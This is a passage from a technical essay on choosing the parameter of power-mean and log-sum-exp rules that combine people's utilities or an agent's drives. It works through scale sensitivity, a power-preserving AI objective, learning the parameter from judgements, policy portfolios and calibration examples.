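A power mean requires utilities to be comparable in more ways than either of the two extreme rules it lies between. A table in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) lists which rules can combine people's utilities under standard conditions, such as treating everyone alike. If nothing is comparable between people, no rule satisfies the conditions (Arrow's impossibility theorem). If we can tell only who is worse off, the rule must depend on the worst-off or the best-off person. If we can compare only the sizes of gains and losses, the rule must be the sum. The other power means are possible only if all the utilities share a zero and a unit.

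Drives have no shared zero or unit, and changing the scale of one drive changes the exchange rates. If a designer doubles the warmth scale, each original unit of warmth counts 2ᵖ times as much under a power mean. At p = 4, the exchange rate for warmth at 8 against food at 4 rises from 8 to 128. Under log-sum-exp at temperature 1, it rises from 55 to about 325,000. Under the sum, it rises only from 1 to 2. The worst-first rule may switch to a different drive.

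The geometric mean of fulfilments (p = 0) is only a partial exception. Multiplying all of one drive's fulfilments by a constant doesn't change the ranking, but moving that drive's zero can, just as changing the ceiling could change the ranking of distances to a shop.

A biological version of this problem appears in the appetite model of Uchida and colleagues, which multiplies every felt shortage by a sensitivity, set to 0.3 in one simulation. If an animal had that sensitivity for only one of two nutrients, that nutrient's weight at n = 4 would fall to 0.3⁴ of its original value, a drop by a factor of about 120.

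Some tasks are less sensitive to scaling. To give priority to the angle of a simulated pendulum, El Mabsout and colleagues square its fulfilment, which doubles its weight at p = 0. They report that without the square the robot would still balance the pendulum but would learn more slowly. Scales matter more when the drives conflict than in this task, where one policy can serve both objectives well because an upright pendulum needs little effort.

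### Deriving the parameter from requirements

Researchers often choose the parameter by convention, as in most of the appetite models.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) instead derives the parameter from the requirement that an AI system increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach many possible goals, without concentrating that power in a few hands. Someone who can choose with certainty between k goals has log₂ k bits of power, so a yes-or-no choice is worth 1 bit. Unreliable options count for less, and with the paper's settings a choice between two coin tosses is worth 0 bits.

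If the people have I₁ to Iₙ bits of power, the system ranks situations by

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + … + 2^(−ξIₙ))

where ξ sets the aversion to inequality. In bits, this is a log-sum-exp soft-minimum, up to a constant factor. In numbers of options, it ranks situations as a power mean with p = −ξ does.

ξ is set to 1 to protect a person's last choice. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, so the sum inside the logarithm is ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1, and the sum stays above 1 no matter how much power the other gains, so the loss always outweighs the gain.

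Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, prove that a set of axioms leads to this formula:

1. Ignoring people whose power stays the same makes the score depend on a sum, with one term per person.
2. If every goal becomes less attainable by the same factor, the ranking must not change. This subtracts the same number of bits from everyone, so each term has to be linear or exponential in bits.
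3. Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must improve the score, which leaves only the exponential that levels off at high power.

The axioms don't determine ξ, but specifying a level of protection does. If k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gains by k other people who start with 1 bit (two options) each can outweigh the loss of one person's last choice. At ξ = 1, this holds for one other person but not for two. For example, if three people have two options each, the system would take away one person's last choice if that gave the other two more than four options each.

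Protection against 1,000 people requires a ξ of nearly 10. At that setting, a bit of power for someone with four options counts about 1,000 times as much as a bit for someone with eight, although neither is close to losing their last choice. Choosing ξ for an extreme case also sets the trade-offs in ordinary cases, so a designer should check both.

Nobody has tested this choice of ξ in a task that involves a trade-off between people. In the 2025 experiment, a simulated robot helped only one person. It learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside in all five training runs.

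To use this method for drives, a designer needs a counterpart to the last choice, such as a limit past which damage is permanent. Suppose the limit for warmth is 10. The designer might require that no relief of hunger and thirst, both at 5, can justify letting warmth worsen from 8 to 10. The other drives can at most fall to zero, so the condition is

10ᵖ − 8ᵖ ≥ 2 · 5ᵖ

which holds for p of about 2.3 or more. For log-sum-exp, the same requirement gives a temperature of at most about 3.9.

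The designer would also have to put the drives on a common scale and reconsider the second axiom. That axiom suits power measured in bits, but subtracting the same amount from every deficit has no obvious meaning for a body.

### Learning the parameter from judgements

A designer who can't state a requirement may still be able to compare cases. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) studies how to recover p and each person's weight from a decision-maker's judgements, which are either numerical scores or choices between two options.

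If the weights are known, the number of scores needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of people, and the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. If the method must also learn the weights, both grow slightly faster than the number of people. Random mistakes increase the number of comparisons needed. In the paper's bound, a 10 per cent error rate multiplies that number by about 1.6, and a 40 per cent rate multiplies it by 25.

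Pardeshi and colleagues ran their main test on data from a US charity that distributes donated food. Earlier researchers had modelled how 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and recipients, valued each possible destination. Pardeshi and colleagues picked a p and random weights, generated noisy judgements from them, and checked whether their algorithm could recover both. The algorithm tries many values of p and adjusts the weights for each.

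With more data and less noise, the algorithm came closer to the true weights. It recovered p less reliably from comparisons when the true value was −1.62 than when it was 1.62, probably because changes in a negative p alter the predictions less. Negative values protect the worst-off, so p is harder to learn in the most relevant range. Because the judgements came from a formula, the test can't show whether real decision-makers follow a power mean.

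With only a few drives, well-chosen questions could quickly narrow the range of p. Preferring deficits of (8, 4, 2) to (10, 1, 1) implies a p above about 1.5. Preferring the meal to the draughty shelter in the worked example implies a p below 4.92. The designer could then ask whether one deficit of 10 is worse than two deficits of 8. A yes implies a p above 3.1, and a no implies one below it.

Learning the weights also solves part of the scale problem, because multiplying a drive's term by a weight w has the same effect as multiplying its deficit by w^(1/p). The judgements can therefore be used to estimate the drives' relative units, but not to detect a misplaced zero unless the method has a parameter for that too. The method also assumes that the utilities are accurate, which for drives means that whoever judges must know how large each deficit is. An animal's choices could supply the comparisons,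 but only if experimenters could measure its internal state.

### Preparing a policy for every p

Kim and colleagues postpone choosing p. They first compute a small set of policies, called a portfolio. For every p from minus infinity to 1, applied to fulfilments, at least one policy in the portfolio must reach a set share α of the best possible score, such as 90 per cent.

The search starts at p = −ln N / ln(1/α), where N is the number of people. For three people and α = 0.9, this is −10.4. At that point the power mean exceeds the lowest fulfilment by a factor of at most 1/α, so the best policy there is also good enough for every lower p. The algorithm then looks for a higher p up to which this policy still meets the target, adds the best policy at the new value, and repeats until p reaches 1.

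The portfolio's size grows at most in proportion to ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the highest to the lowest possible reward. The experiments covered a simulated taxi service, aid after a natural disaster, and an Indian health programme that decides which mothers should get a call from a health worker. The table shows each portfolio's lowest share of the best score across the values of p tested.

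| Task | Policies in portfolio | Lowest share of best score | Optimizations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 1 | 71% | 2 |
| Disaster aid | 2 | 90% | 9 |
| Disaster aid | 4 | 99.8% | 43 |
| Health calls | 1 | 92% | 2 |
| Health calls | 2 | 98% | 7 |
| Taxi | 3 | 97% | 44 |
| Taxi | 10 | 99% | 144 |

A version that uses less computation, with only one optimization per policy, reached 92 per cent with five policies for disaster aid and 94 per cent with two for health calls. In all three tasks the algorithm selected from policies that the researchers had already trained, so the percentages are relative to the best of those policies.

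A portfolio is most useful when it shows that the choice of p hardly matters. In the health programme, a single policy was within 8 per cent of the best at every p. In the disaster task, a single policy could fall 29 per cent short of the best, so someone has to decide how much weight to give the worst-off.

For drives, the method would need a minimum fulfilment above zero, because a reward of zero makes κ infinite. A need that the agent cannot meet also weakens the guarantee. Suppose warmth stays at 2 out of 10 whatever the agent does. Eating gives fulfilments of (2, 8, 8), and waiting gives (2, 6, 8). At p = −4, waiting scores only 0.2 per cent less than eating, because warmth dominates both scores. The algorithm adds the best policy at each p it selects, so with exact optimization it would never choose waiting, but a learning algorithm that stops at a nearly best policy might. A designer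 should therefore also compare policies on the drives that the agent can change.

### A calibration for drives

A designer can also set the parameter from the largest sacrifice that a drive may demand. Let D be the largest deficit the designer expects, d a mild deficit in another drive, and R the highest acceptable exchange rate between them. Solving the exchange-rate formulas for the parameters gives

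p = 1 + ln R / ln(D/d)

T = (D − d) / ln R

Suppose the largest expected deficit is 10, a mild one is 2, and the agent may accept at most 20 units of mild deficit to relieve one unit of the severe one. Then p can be at most 1 + ln 20 / ln 5, or 2.86, and the temperature must be at least 8 / ln 20, or 2.67. The earlier requirement about permanent damage gave a p of at least 2.3 and a temperature of at most 3.9, so a designer who wants to meet both requirements can choose any p from 2.3 to 2.86 or any temperature from 2.67 to 3.9. If the minimum for either parameter had been higher than its maximum, no setting of that parameter could have met both requirements.

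At either of the strictest settings, the cold agent in the worked example eats instead of walking to the draughty shelter. But the two rules agree only at the calibration point, as the exchange rates in the next table show.

| Severe deficit against mild deficit | Power mean, p = 2.86 | Log-sum-exp, T = 2.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 against 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 against 5 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| 5 against 1 | 20 | 4.5 |
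| 10 against 0 | unlimited | 42 |
| 20 against 4 | 20 | 400 |

With the power mean, the designer has to decide how small a deficit in the other drive still deserves protection, because the rate grows without limit as that deficit approaches zero. The unlimited rate applies only to the first small sacrifice, since the other drive gains weight as soon as its deficit grows. With log-sum-exp, the greater danger is a larger deficit than expected. Under either rule, a soft cap at 10 prevents this by keeping the rate against a deficit of 2 from rising above 20.
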